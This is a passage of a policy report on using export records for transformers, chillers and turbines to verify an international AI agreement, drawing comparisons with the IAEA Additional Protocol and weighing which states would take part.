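Export records can also help analysts decide where to search satellite images. Epoch AI found several Amazon data centers in Mississippi after a newspaper article mentioned them. Knowing roughly where to look, its researchers searched images of one county, noticed freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. A delivery address, even an imprecise one, could narrow a search in the same way.

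Equipment records could also help check what a state says about data centers it has declared. Scher and Thiergart propose a check called power accounting, in which inspectors compare the power a data center draws with what its declared chips should need. A similar check would compare the declared load with the capacity of the equipment delivered. If Ruritania had declared its site as a 50 MW data center, three 100 MVA transformers and 82 chillers would be hard to justify.

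Smaller understatements would be easy to miss in the transformer data, because transformers set only an upper limit on the site's load. Two of the three transformers could carry the site's declared 156 MW, with the third as a spare. Running all three would supply 285 MW at the same power factor, enough for another 83,000 H100s. The chillers set a much tighter limit, because 82 of them can remove little more heat than the declared load produces. An operator who wanted to use the spare transformer for extra chips would have to buy about 68 more chillers, which would appear in the exchange if they crossed a border.

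The same method could work for a whole country, but not with transformers, because a national grid buys so many that three more would not stand out. Coolant distribution units would work better because almost nothing except dense computing uses them. Suppose Ruritania declared 200 MW of liquid-cooled computing, while exporters reported sending it units with a total capacity of 300 MW. If a fifth of the declared load is a reasonable allowance for spares, 60 MW of cooling remains unexplained, enough for B200s with the computing power of about 72,000 H100s. The verification body would then have to find out whether the extra units had gone to a supercomputer, had replaced worn-out ones or were still in a warehouse.

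## What would an AI agreement have to provide?

To support the sharing of equipment export data, an AI agreement would have to provide three things that the Additional Protocol lacks: a list of each state's data centers to compare with the exports, reports that arrive within weeks, and a clear right to visit any address where an exporter sent equipment. No existing proposal provides these for power and cooling equipment. The closest is the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has versions of all three for AI chips.

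### What existing proposals say about trade data

*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, from 2024, suggests that governments compare a region's imports with what its declared facilities need. A sudden, large excess of AI chips or "other critical components" would indicate a violation. The paper does not specify the other components, and both of the evasion methods it lists, making chips domestically and using older ones, concern chips. The paper's precedent is Blue Lantern, a US program in which officials check sales of American defense equipment before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. An equipment exchange would also need some check after delivery, because a machine can be moved without the exporter knowing.

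Suppliers can also report what they see. Baker and colleagues would not rely on supplier information alone, but they argue that evading a weak check can expose a cheating state to a stronger one. For example, a government that built a data center underwater to avoid satellites might have to hire one of the few companies with the right experience, and that company's staff could report the project.

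The argument works best when there are few suppliers. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and therefore the steel pressure vessels an underwater site needs. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cable. A data center on land needs concrete, structural steel and air-conditioning contractors, which tens of thousands of firms can supply. Transformers fall in between, since about 130 companies can build the largest ones. An engineer who installs a 100 MVA transformer at a supposed industrial park might still notice what the building is for. The draft by Scher and colleagues already includes suppliers among the whistleblowers states must protect.

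That draft also defines "AI hardware" to include power supplies and cooling equipment. The definition covers computer hardware, so it may mean the power supply inside a server rather than the transformer outside the building. Either way, the duties to register equipment and give notice of transfers apply only to chips.

Krawec maps 24 IAEA tools to AI, including the Voluntary Reporting Scheme. In the AI version of that scheme, developers publish summaries of their computing use and announce outside audits instead of reporting trade data. Krawec also suggests a public database of AI news and documents that would include shipping information on computing hardware, and rates it highly feasible because nobody needs a government's permission to build one. Researchers could add public shipment records for transformers and chillers to such a database.

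In Koopmanschap and Barten's taxonomy of eight proposals, seven include a register of chip locations and five include monitoring of power consumption, but the taxonomy has no category for trade in power and cooling equipment.

### The case for tracking chips instead

Scher and Thiergart give three reasons to track chips rather than data centers, and all three count against an equipment exchange. First, scattered sites of 5,000 chips draw too little power to stand out. Second, the agreement limits the chips themselves. A register of every data center above 5 MW would include sites that run governments' classified networks, and inspectors who got inside one would end up looking for AI chips anyway. Third, fewer than 20 factories make AI chips, compared with the 324 that make large transformers. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the report repeats the advice to track chips.

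Scher and colleagues also rate each method by the size of cluster it can find. They consider supply-chain tracking very useful to international inspectors for clusters as small as 16 H100s, but power monitoring very useful only for clusters of 10,000 or more. Export records for transformers are unlikely to reveal smaller clusters than direct measurement of power would.

This is a convincing case for starting with chips, but a weaker one against also collecting equipment data, because chip tracking works best for chips that have not yet left the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if tracking of new chips succeeds, no new chips can reach hidden sites, so inspectors need to search for such sites only when the agreement begins. At that point about a million chips might be unaccounted for. Data on power equipment would provide evidence about them that did not depend on chip records.

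However, an exchange that covered only new shipments would miss sites that were already running when the agreement began, because they would already have their transformers. Exporters would therefore have to report past sales as well. Scher and colleagues plan something similar for chips, using manufacturers' sales records from the previous few years. Makers of large transformers should be able to do the same, because they build to order and give each unit a serial number. Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip lasts only a few years, so the need would fade with time, and the exchange would matter most at the start, when its members had the least experience running it.

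Equipment records could also provide a check on chip records that a government had falsified. If chip records had a 30% chance of missing a secret site and equipment records had a 60% chance, both would miss it 18% of the time, assuming the two failures were independent. They would not be fully independent, because a government careful enough to defeat one check would try to defeat the other.

### A voluntary start and a binding duty

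The Protocol and MIRI's draft settle most of the design questions differently.

| Question | Additional Protocol, for nuclear equipment | Draft by Scher and colleagues, for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| When does the exporter report? | Within 60 days after each quarter | At least 14 days before a transfer |
| Does the importer report? | Only when asked | Yes, by coordinating receipt and updating a chip register every 90 days |
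| Who can change the technical rules? | The IAEA's Board, with expert advice | A technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto |
| Who sees the data? | Authorized IAEA staff | The technical body, the United States and China |
| How soon can inspectors visit? | Usually after 24 hours' notice | Within 24 hours, if the United States and China both approve |

A voluntary exchange could begin before any treaty. Scher and colleagues outline a path in which states first track hardware and make limited declarations. The United States and China then exchange confidential yearly reports that include the location and capacity of their data centers, and other countries begin to disclose information voluntarily. Binding limits come later. Three or four exporting governments could use the early years to learn how often delivery addresses are wrong and how many harmless purchases look suspicious.

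A voluntary scheme would be a poor permanent arrangement. A missing report might mean that a country had exported nothing or that it had chosen not to report, and a buyer with something to hide could order from a country that did not report. The sensible course is a voluntary trial followed by a binding duty on countries to report. At both stages, governments would probably need laws that compel companies to report their exports.

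### Before or after shipment

With 14 days' notice, the verification body would hear about the South Korean transformers on 18 December, while under the Protocol's deadlines it might not hear until 30 May.

The draft's rule for chips goes further by requiring the technical body to approve each transfer in advance. That would be excessive for transformers, because most of them are for ordinary grids and a delayed approval could leave a town without power after a breakdown. Requiring notice but not approval, as the basic arrangement for drug precursors does, would give most of the warning with much less disruption.

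Even so, advance notice creates work for exporters, who would have to correct many notices because shipping dates slip and buyers cancel. If the exchange covered 100,000 shipments a year, about 400 notices would arrive each working day. As a compromise, the agreement could require advance notice only for the largest transformers and turbines, whose makers usually know the delivery date months ahead. For chillers and smaller transformers, exporters could report monthly, within 15 days of the month's end. The longest wait would then be about 45 days instead of 149.

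### What importers should report

Routine import reports would give the verification body a second account of each shipment to compare with the export declaration, but many mismatches would be innocent, and a secret site might produce none. Import reports would help most with shipments from suppliers outside the exchange, which would have no export declaration, but the government under suspicion would be supplying those reports.

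Confirmation on request takes less work, but a request worded like the IAEA's would reveal what the verification body already knew. The body could avoid this by asking Ruritania to list every transformer above 60 MVA that arrived in the first quarter, with its serial number and present location, instead of asking it to confirm one 100 MVA transformer from South Korea. If Ruritania left out the three transformers at the industrial park, the omission would be much harder to explain than a mismatch in annual totals.

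### Who may change the list

An equipment list would need regular revision, because more efficient chips would soon leave its size thresholds too high. New designs could also make some entries useless. An underwater data center, for example, is cooled by the sea and needs no chillers or cooling towers, so the purchases to watch would be pressure vessels and submarine power cable. Teague and colleagues think a cheating state is more likely to build underground or disguise the site as a factory, but the list should still allow for unexpected designs.

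Under the Protocol, a board can make amendments on expert advice, but it had made none by 2023. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can immediately change some rules, including the limits on training and on the size of unmonitored chip clusters, if delay would be dangerous. The change lasts thirty days unless the United States and China agree to extend it. That would be too short for an equipment list, since exporters would barely have time to change their forms before the entry lapsed. The two-country veto could also block changes as effectively as the IAEA's search for consensus.

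A better rule for equipment might let the technical staff add an item for one year, after giving exporters 90 days' notice. The entry would then become permanent unless a majority of members objected. States could accept this more easily than a similar power over chips, because listing a transformer would only require a report and wouldn't stop the sale.

### Who sees the data

Equipment declarations would contain information that companies and governments want to keep private. A competitor could use them to identify a supplier's customers, and a saboteur could use them to find the transformers that a city depends on.

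Article 15 of the Protocol's model text requires the IAEA to maintain "a stringent regime" to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets and other confidential information. The regime must include rules for handling information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for dealing with breaches. The Board of Governors approves and periodically reviews it. According to Scher and colleagues, Agency staff face criminal penalties for leaks. These rules reduce the risk of leaks but don't eliminate it. For example, the Agency's restricted 2018 implementation report appeared on a blog.

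MIRI's draft contains a similar duty to protect secrets, but it also requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. This makes sense for chips, because each of those countries would want to check the other for itself. For power equipment, it could deter exporters from taking part, because South Korean and German manufacturers would be giving their order books to two governments whose own companies compete with them.

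The Article 15 model suits equipment better, perhaps with two levels of access. The body's analysts would see complete declarations, while member governments would see only yearly totals for each country. If an importing state failed to explain a shipment, the body could show other governments the full record with the exporting state's permission. Scher and colleagues describe a similar rule, common among intelligence services, that a service may not pass on information without the consent of the service that supplied it. The drawback is that the United States and China would have to trust the analysts' judgment about which shipments deserved attention.

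### What happens when a question stays open

An inspection would settle most cases quickly, because servers are unmistakable from inside a building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today and says that it has the strongest precedent of any verification method, but that it is labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The agreement therefore has to specify which questions justify a visit.

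For transformers, a state should be able to answer the body's questions in 14 days instead of the 60 that the IAEA allows. Even then, the pattern of exports might not look suspicious until the chillers and generators had shipped too. If an answer was unsatisfactory, inspectors should be able to visit any address that the exporter or importer had named and look around at once, without taking environmental samples first.

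MIRI's draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, which would be plenty for most countries. But if 50 of the roughly 500 alarms produced by the crude test in the previous section came from one large importer, the limit would cover fewer than half of them. The approval rule is a bigger problem, because the United States and China must both agree to each inspection, so either could block a visit to its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The same rule would make an AI agreement more credible, but harder for the United States and China to accept.

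Questions can also arise about declared sites. If a data center bought far more transformer capacity than its load required, inspectors could compare the building with its plans, preferably during construction, and look for rooms that the plans did not show. Baker and colleagues borrow this practice, called design information verification, from the IAEA.

### A sample declaration

The form below covers the first of the three transformers that South Korea sends to the secret site in Ruritania. The company names and serial number are invented. The last column compares each field with the IAEA's form for nuclear exports.

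| Field | Sample entry | On the nuclear form? |
|---|---|---|
| Listed item | Liquid-filled transformer above 10 MVA, customs code 8504.23 | Yes, but with an Annex II number |
| Rating | 100 MVA, 220 kV to 33 kV | Yes, as capacity |
| Quantity and serial number | 1 unit, no. 48817 | Yes |
| Manufacturer | Sample Electric, Changwon | Yes |
| Order | Unit 1 of 3, 300 MVA in total | No |
| Buyer | Ruritania Park Properties | Only if it is also the user |
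| User | Same as buyer | Yes |
| Place of use | Plot 14, East Industrial Park, with map coordinates | Address only |
| Source of the address | Sales contract, and a site visit by the maker's engineers | No |
| Stated use | Power supply for an industrial park | No |
| Route | Direct by sea, no dealer | No |
| Date of departure | 1 January | Yes |
| Installation report | Due 30 days after installation | No |

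The order field shows when several transformers are part of one purchase. A single 100 MVA transformer could be a replacement for an old unit, but an order of three for a new industrial park is worth asking about. The source of the address helps an analyst judge its reliability, since an address that the maker's engineers have visited is better evidence than one copied from a dealer's invoice.

The stated use is the least reliable entry, because it repeats what the buyer said. It is still worth asking for, because if inspectors later found servers on Plot 14, the false answer would help show that the concealment was deliberate.

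The installation report addresses a weakness of the nuclear form, which gives only the intended place of use. Manufacturers often supervise the installation of their largest transformers, so the exporter could usually confirm the final location. If Ruritania's power company took the transformer to a depot and installed it with its own staff, the importing government would have to file the report instead. A missing report would be a reason to ask where the transformer was.

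The form leaves out the price. Companies guard it closely, and the rating already gives the size of the machine.

### A list to compare the declarations with

The sample declaration is evidence of an undeclared data center only if Ruritania has also given the verification body a list of its data centers and Plot 14 is not on it.

MIRI's draft agreement would supply part of such a list. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each state would have to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, giving the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips. The register would not cover power or cooling. It would also omit data centers without AI chips, so those would still cause false alarms.

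A register that listed only AI sites could produce many false alarms. Suppose that in one year 500 shipments go to registered AI sites, 1,000 to ordinary data centers and 10 to a secret AI site, and that analysts can recognize all of them as data center purchases. The register would leave 1,010 shipments unexplained, of which about 1% went to the secret site. If it also listed every ordinary data center, only the 10 shipments to the secret site would be unexplained.

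A useful entry would give the site's coordinates, owner, maximum load, transformer and cooling capacity, and whether it contains AI chips. Matching shipments to listed sites would have to allow for distance, because a substation may be a kilometer or more from the building it serves. States would also have to list a site as soon as they decided to build it. Otherwise, every legitimate project would be flagged when its first transformer shipped. Krawec's hardware inventories would provide much of this detail for sites already in operation.

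Governments will be reluctant to list military and intelligence data centers. Harack and colleagues describe a method that might help, called a cryptographic commitment, although they discuss it mainly for AI models and other digital records. A commitment is a short string of characters computed from a piece of data. It does not reveal the data, but it makes any later change to the data detectable. Ruritania could submit a commitment for each sensitive site, computed from the site's entry and a secret random number that stops others from guessing the address. If the body then asked about Plot 14, Ruritania could reveal that one entry and prove that the site had been on the list all along, while keeping the other sites secret.

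A complete list would also let a cheating state declare the secret site as an ordinary data center. The address would then match, and the comparison would show no discrepancy. Equipment data might still expose the lie if the site received more equipment than the declared load required, or many coolant distribution units. But the site in the example uses air-cooled H100s, so if Ruritania declared its true load of 156 MW and lied only about the chips, every transformer and chiller would fit the false entry. The verification body would need chip records or a visit to find out what was inside.

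## Which states would refuse to take part?

Most states would probably agree to report their exports of power and cooling equipment. India accepted export reporting even though it rejected nearly everything else in the Additional Protocol. Governments would be far more reluctant to list their own data centers and let inspectors in. Russia seems the most likely to refuse, and a refusal by China would do the most damage. These are judgments based on states' interests and their behavior in similar arrangements, since nobody has proposed sharing data on this equipment and no government has had to take a position.

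### Who has joined the Additional Protocol

At the end of 2025, 138 states without nuclear weapons had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026). Another 46 had only the comprehensive agreement, and four had neither. A year earlier, the figures were 137, 47 and four, according to the Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. The IAEA gives a total of 144 because it also counts the five nuclear-weapon states and India. The Arms Control Association (2026) still cited that number in September 2026.

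Few states now join the Additional Protocol. Rockwood (2018), in *Evaluation of the Impact of the Model Additional Protocol on Non-Nuclear-Weapon States*, counted 127 non-nuclear-weapon states that had joined by the end of 2017. Only 11 more joined in the next eight years. At that pace, the remaining 50 would take until the 2060s to join.

Many of the states without an Additional Protocol in force have little to declare. Among states without nuclear weapons, 54 of the 64 with nuclear facilities (84%) have a Protocol in force, compared with 68% of the 124 without them. The states in the second group that lack a Protocol include the Bahamas, Tonga and Tuvalu, whose governments may see no point in the paperwork. An equipment exchange could work without a Pacific island state that has no large data center.

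The ten states that have nuclear facilities but no Additional Protocol in force are a more serious concern. Algeria, Belarus, Iran and Malaysia have signed a Protocol but not brought it into force. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Venezuela have taken no steps toward one. States with nuclear facilities have joined more often than those without, but the ten include Iran and Syria, which the IAEA has investigated for undeclared nuclear work. The worry that troublesome states can decline is therefore partly right.

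Some governments are willing to take part but don't know what they have to declare. *Tools and Methodologies to Support Implementation of the IAEA's Additional Protocol* (Kovacic, Cain and colleagues, 2017) describes US workshops for such countries. Officials search company websites, news and scientific papers for activities they may have missed, run each one through a program that asks yes-or-no questions, and leave with a draft declaration. An exchange of equipment export data would need something similar, since few governments know which of their companies export chillers.

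### The reasons that holdouts give

At the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in May 2026, Brazil argued that Additional Protocols are voluntary and that nobody may make them a condition for exercising rights under the treaty (Brazil, 2026). It also argued that its existing inspections give credible assurance. Since 1991, Brazil and Argentina have checked each other's nuclear material through a joint agency, ABACC, which works alongside the IAEA. Finally, Brazil argued that states with nuclear weapons must disarm if they want others to accept more controls.

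Brazil's argument from existing inspections is incomplete. It cited the IAEA's finding that nobody had diverted declared nuclear material, but the Protocol is mainly meant to find material and activities that a state has not declared. Brazil is also building a nuclear-powered submarine and negotiating special inspection procedures to protect sensitive information about it. This may be another reason to avoid wider access, although Brazil did not connect the two.

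Argentina has been less explicit. At the same conference, Argentina (2026) asked for a short final text with balanced references to safeguards. In another statement, it praised the joint system with Brazil and insisted that every state meet its safeguards obligations. Argentina doesn't explain in either statement why it has no Additional Protocol, but both are consistent with relying on ABACC.

Egypt Today's *Egypt advocates for NPT to include all Middle East countries ‘without exception’* (2025) reports that Egypt's foreign ministry demanded that every state in the region join the treaty and accept comprehensive safeguards. Israel is the only state there that has not joined. The ministry was not discussing the Additional Protocol, but Egypt objects to double standards and is unlikely to volunteer for more inspection while Israel accepts less.

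Other states share Brazil's and Egypt's views. At a 2024 meeting to prepare for the review conference, a group of states asked for a clear line between legal obligations on safeguards and voluntary measures, according to the United Nations record. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) traces much of the resentment to the treaty's division of the world into nuclear "haves" and "have nots".

An AI agreement could provoke the same resentment. A country with no leading AI company might ask why it should list its data centers to protect the position of the two countries that have most of them. The draft by Scher and colleagues partly addresses this complaint by applying the same limits on training everywhere, but it also gives the United States and China vetoes that no other country has.

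The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that states are much more willing to join an agreement when its rules are the same for everyone. It bans chemical weapons for every member, and Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Iran have all joined despite its reporting rules and inspections, though none of them has an Additional Protocol in force. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to an AI agreement, because few governments thought they were giving up anything valuable when they renounced nerve gas, whereas many think AI will make them rich.

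Brazil, Argentina and Egypt object to the closer scrutiny of their domestic activities that the Additional Protocol would bring, and to accepting it while other states do not. None of them gives export reporting as a reason. Brazil and Argentina belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so they already control their sales of nuclear equipment.

### Saudi Arabia's narrower deal

The United States spent more than a decade asking Saudi Arabia to adopt the Protocol as a condition of nuclear cooperation. In July 2026 the two governments signed a cooperation agreement without it. The Arms Control Association, which opposes the deal, has analyzed the documents the Trump administration sent to Congress in August.

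Instead of the Protocol, Saudi Arabia agreed to a separate safeguards arrangement that the IAEA would carry out at "covered sites", where cooperation with the United States takes place. Inspectors could visit these sites on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already there. They would have no extra powers elsewhere, so the arrangement could not serve the Protocol's main purpose, which is to look for undeclared activities across the country.

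The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, took a more favorable view in September. *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says* (Murphy, 2026) reports that he called the Protocol the ideal arrangement but said the Agency would get "very, very similar" powers for enrichment and other sensitive activities. The two assessments are compatible, since the strong powers Grossi described would still apply at only a few sites.

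Under the deal, Saudi Arabia would have to tell the IAEA what nuclear materials and technology it imports from the United States and where they are. That is more than the Protocol requires of importers, so a government that rejects a general reporting duty may accept a stricter one for imports from a supplier whose goods it wants. The same approach might get a Gulf state to report every transformer and chiller at sites that use American AI chips, though it would not reveal a site that used smuggled chips.

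The Saudi deal also shows the risk of relying on suppliers to impose conditions. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) explains that US law bars the president from sending Congress a required assessment of a new cooperation agreement if the other country is not applying a Protocol. The bar lifts 90 days after the president reports that the agreement would serve US security and not contribute to proliferation. American companies stood to gain from the Saudi deal, and the administration dropped the condition, filing such a report in November 2025. Since 2011, the Nuclear Suppliers Group has made a Protocol or a regional arrangement a condition for selling enrichment technology, but its guidelines are not binding.

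### Iran joined for five years

Iran applied the Protocol from 2016 to 2021 under its nuclear deal with major powers, without ratifying it. The United States left the deal in 2018. In February 2021, Iran told the IAEA that it would stop applying the Protocol on February 23, according to a timeline by ABC17 News.

Relations have since become much worse. The IAEA (2026) reports that in November 2025 Iran declared that it had terminated a more recent agreement, reached in Cairo. In January 2026 the Agency warned Iran that without declarations and access it could not conclude that declared nuclear material was still in peaceful use.

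A state can join a reporting system as part of a bargain and leave when the bargain collapses. If a state left an equipment exchange, the verification body would lose the country's list of data centers and the right to send inspectors. But exporters would go on reporting what they sold to the country, and the body would keep the reports it already had. Those would stay useful for a long time, because a large transformer can run for decades.

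### What nuclear-armed states accepted

States with nuclear weapons could pick which of the Protocol's measures to accept, so their choices are a good guide to what powerful governments will tolerate.

| | India | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment exports | Declares all listed exports | Declares exports to states without nuclear weapons | Model text |
| Equipment imports | No duty to confirm | Confirms on request if the exporter has no nuclear weapons | Model text |
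| Manufacture at home | No duty to declare | Declares work linked to the fuel cycle of a state without nuclear weapons | Model text |
| Extra inspector visits | None | Yes, mostly to help check other states | Model text |
| General exception | Leaves alone activities outside safeguards | None comparable | May withhold information of national security significance |

India's protocol, under which it helps the IAEA monitor other countries, is the closest thing to a treaty about export reports alone. The draft in the IAEA's *The Conclusion of Safeguards Agreements and of Additional Protocols* (2009) requires India to declare only its exports of uranium and thorium and its exports of listed equipment. For equipment, India gives the same details as other states, including the location of intended use, by the same deadline. It must also answer the IAEA's questions about its declarations, but only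 where the answer would help safeguards in a state that has accepted them on all its nuclear activities. At India's request, the text adds that the protocol must not interfere with nuclear work that India does outside safeguards.

Britain drew the line differently. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2024) requires a declaration for a sale of reactor parts to Japan but not for the same sale to France. This exemption is reasonable for nuclear safeguards, because France already has nuclear weapons and the IAEA is not trying to find out whether it is building them. A similar exemption would make no sense in an AI agreement, because the United States and China have the most computing power, and exempting sales to leading AI states would leave out the two recipients that matter most.

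The American text is the most generous of the three. Kovacic and colleagues describe it as the model text with an added right to leave out information of national security significance. The United States would surely ask for the same right in an AI agreement, to protect military and intelligence data centers. But that right would cover only what the United States itself declares. If South Korea reported shipping three large transformers to a classified site in Virginia, the verification body would see that heavy equipment had gone to an address with no declared data center. The United States would have to explain the site in some limited way, or persuade South Korea not to report the sale.

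All three governments were mainly helping to check others' compliance, whereas in an equipment exchange the United States and China would be helping to check their own.

### What has persuaded states to join

Rockwood surveyed 20 states that had an Additional Protocol, along with Euratom, the European Union's nuclear body. Respondents reported burdens, especially at the start, including new laws, extra staff and training for companies and research institutes, but they considered the benefits greater. Almost all received fewer IAEA inspections afterwards, because the agency could relax its routine checks once it had a fuller picture of the country. Respondents also mentioned better control over exports and imports, and more trust from other governments.

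The survey covered only states that had joined the Additional Protocol, so it cannot show what would persuade the others to join. The main benefit of joining the Protocol is fewer inspections, but a state joining an AI agreement would be accepting its first. An AI agreement could offer a similar benefit by promising fewer inspections to states that share equipment data than to states that do not.

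Some governments might want better customs data for their own reasons. For example, a country whose grid is short of transformers may want to know how many are going to data centers, and who is selling them.

In at least one case, trade has been a stronger incentive than trust. India negotiated its Additional Protocol soon after the United States agreed to end India's long exclusion from nuclear commerce, and the preamble mentions India's wish to expand civil nuclear cooperation. For AI, the equivalent incentive would be access to advanced chips. States that lose nothing by staying out have little reason to join. The United States signed nuclear cooperation agreements with Brazil and Argentina without requiring an Additional Protocol, and the nuclear suppliers' guidelines accept the two countries' regional system as a substitute.

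Reputation also matters to some states. The UAE (2025) called the Protocol "indispensable" and urged every state that had not adopted it to do so promptly. In a later statement, it presented its nuclear energy program as a model for others.

### How the main states might respond

The table gives a judgment for each state or group and the kind of evidence behind it. A government's behavior in a similar regime is better evidence than an inference from its interests, because the government has had to make a choice. A stated position on AI verification would be better still, but recent American and Chinese statements are about AI risk and regulation in general.

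| State or group | Report exports? | Report on its own territory? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Probably, if China does | Only with large exceptions | Conduct, and remarks on regulation |
| China | Possibly | Probably not | Conduct, and interest |
| Russia | Probably not | No | Conduct |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Probably | Conduct |
| Saudi Arabia | Probably | Only in a deal with a supplier | Conduct |
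| India | Probably | Probably not | Conduct |
| Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea | Yes, if competitors do | Probably | Conduct, and interest |

**The United States** has sent mixed signals. Reuters reported in early November 2026 that President Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". An agreement that bound China equally could meet the condition in his first remark, but international inspectors in American data centers would be hard to reconcile with the second.

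The United States has accepted this kind of reporting before, though its Additional Protocol took more than ten years to come into force. It might value an exchange of export data for the information about data centers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia. Its main reason to refuse is that an exchange limited to exports would reveal much more about American sites than about Chinese ones.

**China** has recently sounded more worried about AI than the United States has. On 3 November 2026, its economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. The same month, an essay from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) could threaten human survival. Carnegie Endowment analyst Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language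 on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet. These statements make an agreement with China more plausible, but they are poor evidence that it would accept verification, since a government can fear AI, regulate it strictly at home and still keep foreign inspectors out.

China's conduct also suggests it would accept trade reporting. It has accepted a limited Additional Protocol and asked INCB to extend the voluntary notice system for drug ingredients to more chemicals, both of which involve reporting on trade. An exchange limited to exports would suit China well because it supplies most of its own equipment. It would share information about its customers and learn a good deal about American construction.

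The United States would object to sharing only export data. It would want China to report domestic sales too, and China is least likely to agree to that. The two countries could compromise by both reporting domestic sales of large equipment. China would report its transformer sales, and the United States would report the gas turbines that American factories sell to American data centers. China would give up more, because nearly every data center needs transformers and many don't use turbines, so it would probably ask for something else in return.

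**Russia** is unlikely to share details of individual shipments. It stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Those figures would have helped other governments trace goods that reached it despite sanctions, and reports listing transformers' serial numbers and delivery addresses would help them much more. Russia has accepted a limited Additional Protocol, but it did so when its relations with the West were better. It might change its mind about sharing export data if sanctions ended, or if an AI agreement gave it a status it wanted.

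Among **the Gulf states**, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain have Additional Protocols in force, while Qatar, Oman and Saudi Arabia have taken no steps toward one. The Emirates would probably join, judging by their enthusiasm for nuclear inspections. They also have a commercial motive, because buyers of American chips benefit if Washington believes the chips aren't being diverted. Saudi Arabia would probably prefer a bilateral deal, as it did for nuclear technology. A Gulf government would have more reason to hesitate if regional rivals received the data, because they could use a list of large transformers to choose targets.

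**India** would most likely offer what it offered the IAEA: reports on its exports, but little about itself. It kept its unsafeguarded nuclear program out of the IAEA's reach and would have a similar motive to shield government computing. It would also renew its complaint about unequal treaties if the agreement gave special rights to the United States and China. Access to chips might change its position, as access to nuclear trade once did.

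**Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea** all have Additional Protocols in force, so they already collect this kind of information from exporters and send it to an international body. Their objection would be commercial, because they would have to ask hundreds of manufacturers for customers' names and addresses. The manufacturers would complain that they could lose business to Chinese competitors, which might not have to report. Most buyers wouldn't change suppliers over a confidential form, particularly when they wait years for a transformer.

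The four states might also be slow to take part. Sweden signed its Additional Protocol in 1998 and ratified it in 2000, but did not apply it until April 2004, once every EU member and the European Commission had ratified. Germany and Italy could face a similar delay. Voluntary reporting also has a poor record for ordinary goods, since few exporters used the notice system for unlisted drug ingredients. To reassure the suppliers, the agreement could delay the reporting duty until states with a set share of the export trade have joined.

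### What each refusal would cost

The exchange would still have data on a state that stays out but buys its equipment abroad, because exporters would report what they sold to it, as they do under the Protocol. Similarly, the Observatory of Economic Complexity has a figure for Russia's imports of large transformers in 2023, even though Russia had by then stopped publishing detailed trade statistics. That figure almost certainly comes from the exporting countries' data.

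How the verification body could use such reports depends on which commitment the state has refused. Suppose a Gulf state joins the AI agreement but not the equipment exchange. It still has to declare its large AI sites, so a German report of transformers going to an unlisted address could point to a violation. If the state has also refused the agreement, it has no duty to declare anything, so the same report would not point to a violation. Other governments could still use the reports to estimate how much capacity the country was building. They could respond by holding back chips or reconsidering their own limits, but they could not send inspectors.

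Refusal by a large producer does more harm than refusal by a small one. The table uses the Observatory's 2023 trade values to estimate how much of the export trade would remain visible after a refusal. A country outside the five largest exporters has a smaller share than the fifth, so in those cases the table gives the visible share as a range or a lower limit.

| Who takes part | Transformers above 10 MVA | Gas turbines above 5 MW, without generators |
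|---|---|---|
| Everyone except Russia | Over 93% | Over 93% |
| Everyone except South Korea | 92% | Over 93% |
| Everyone except the United States | Over 93% | 62% |
| Everyone except China | 76% | Over 93% |
| Everyone except the United States and China | 70% to 76% | 56% to 62% |
| Only Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea | 14% to 26% | 14% to 27% |

These figures are shares of trade, which met only about 13% of world demand for large transformers. Without China, export declarations would therefore cover about a tenth of the world's new large transformers.

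The percentages also describe ordinary buyers, but a government planning a secret site would choose a supplier that does not report. If that supplier were Chinese, China's customs statistics would still give a rough idea of how much went to each country, but not the addresses. Even a smaller producer such as Türkiye could easily supply three transformers. A non-participating exporter that few countries buy from would be less useful to a cheating state, because a sudden order would attract attention.

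If the exchange also covered domestic sales, China's absence would leave an even larger gap in the data, because most of what Chinese factories make stays in the country.

If the United States refused to take part, foreign suppliers could still report, without US consent, most of the large transformers going to American sites, but the exchange would lose its main source of reports on gas turbines.

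The United States would probably press its supplier countries not to report. South Korea and Japan depend on it for their defense, and Mexico sends most of its exports there. If Washington objected to an international body collecting the addresses of American data centers, those governments would have strong reasons to stay out too, or to leave sales to the United States out of their declarations. Without the United States, South Korea and Mexico, the system would miss at least 15% of the trade in large transformers and a much larger share of the reports about American sites.
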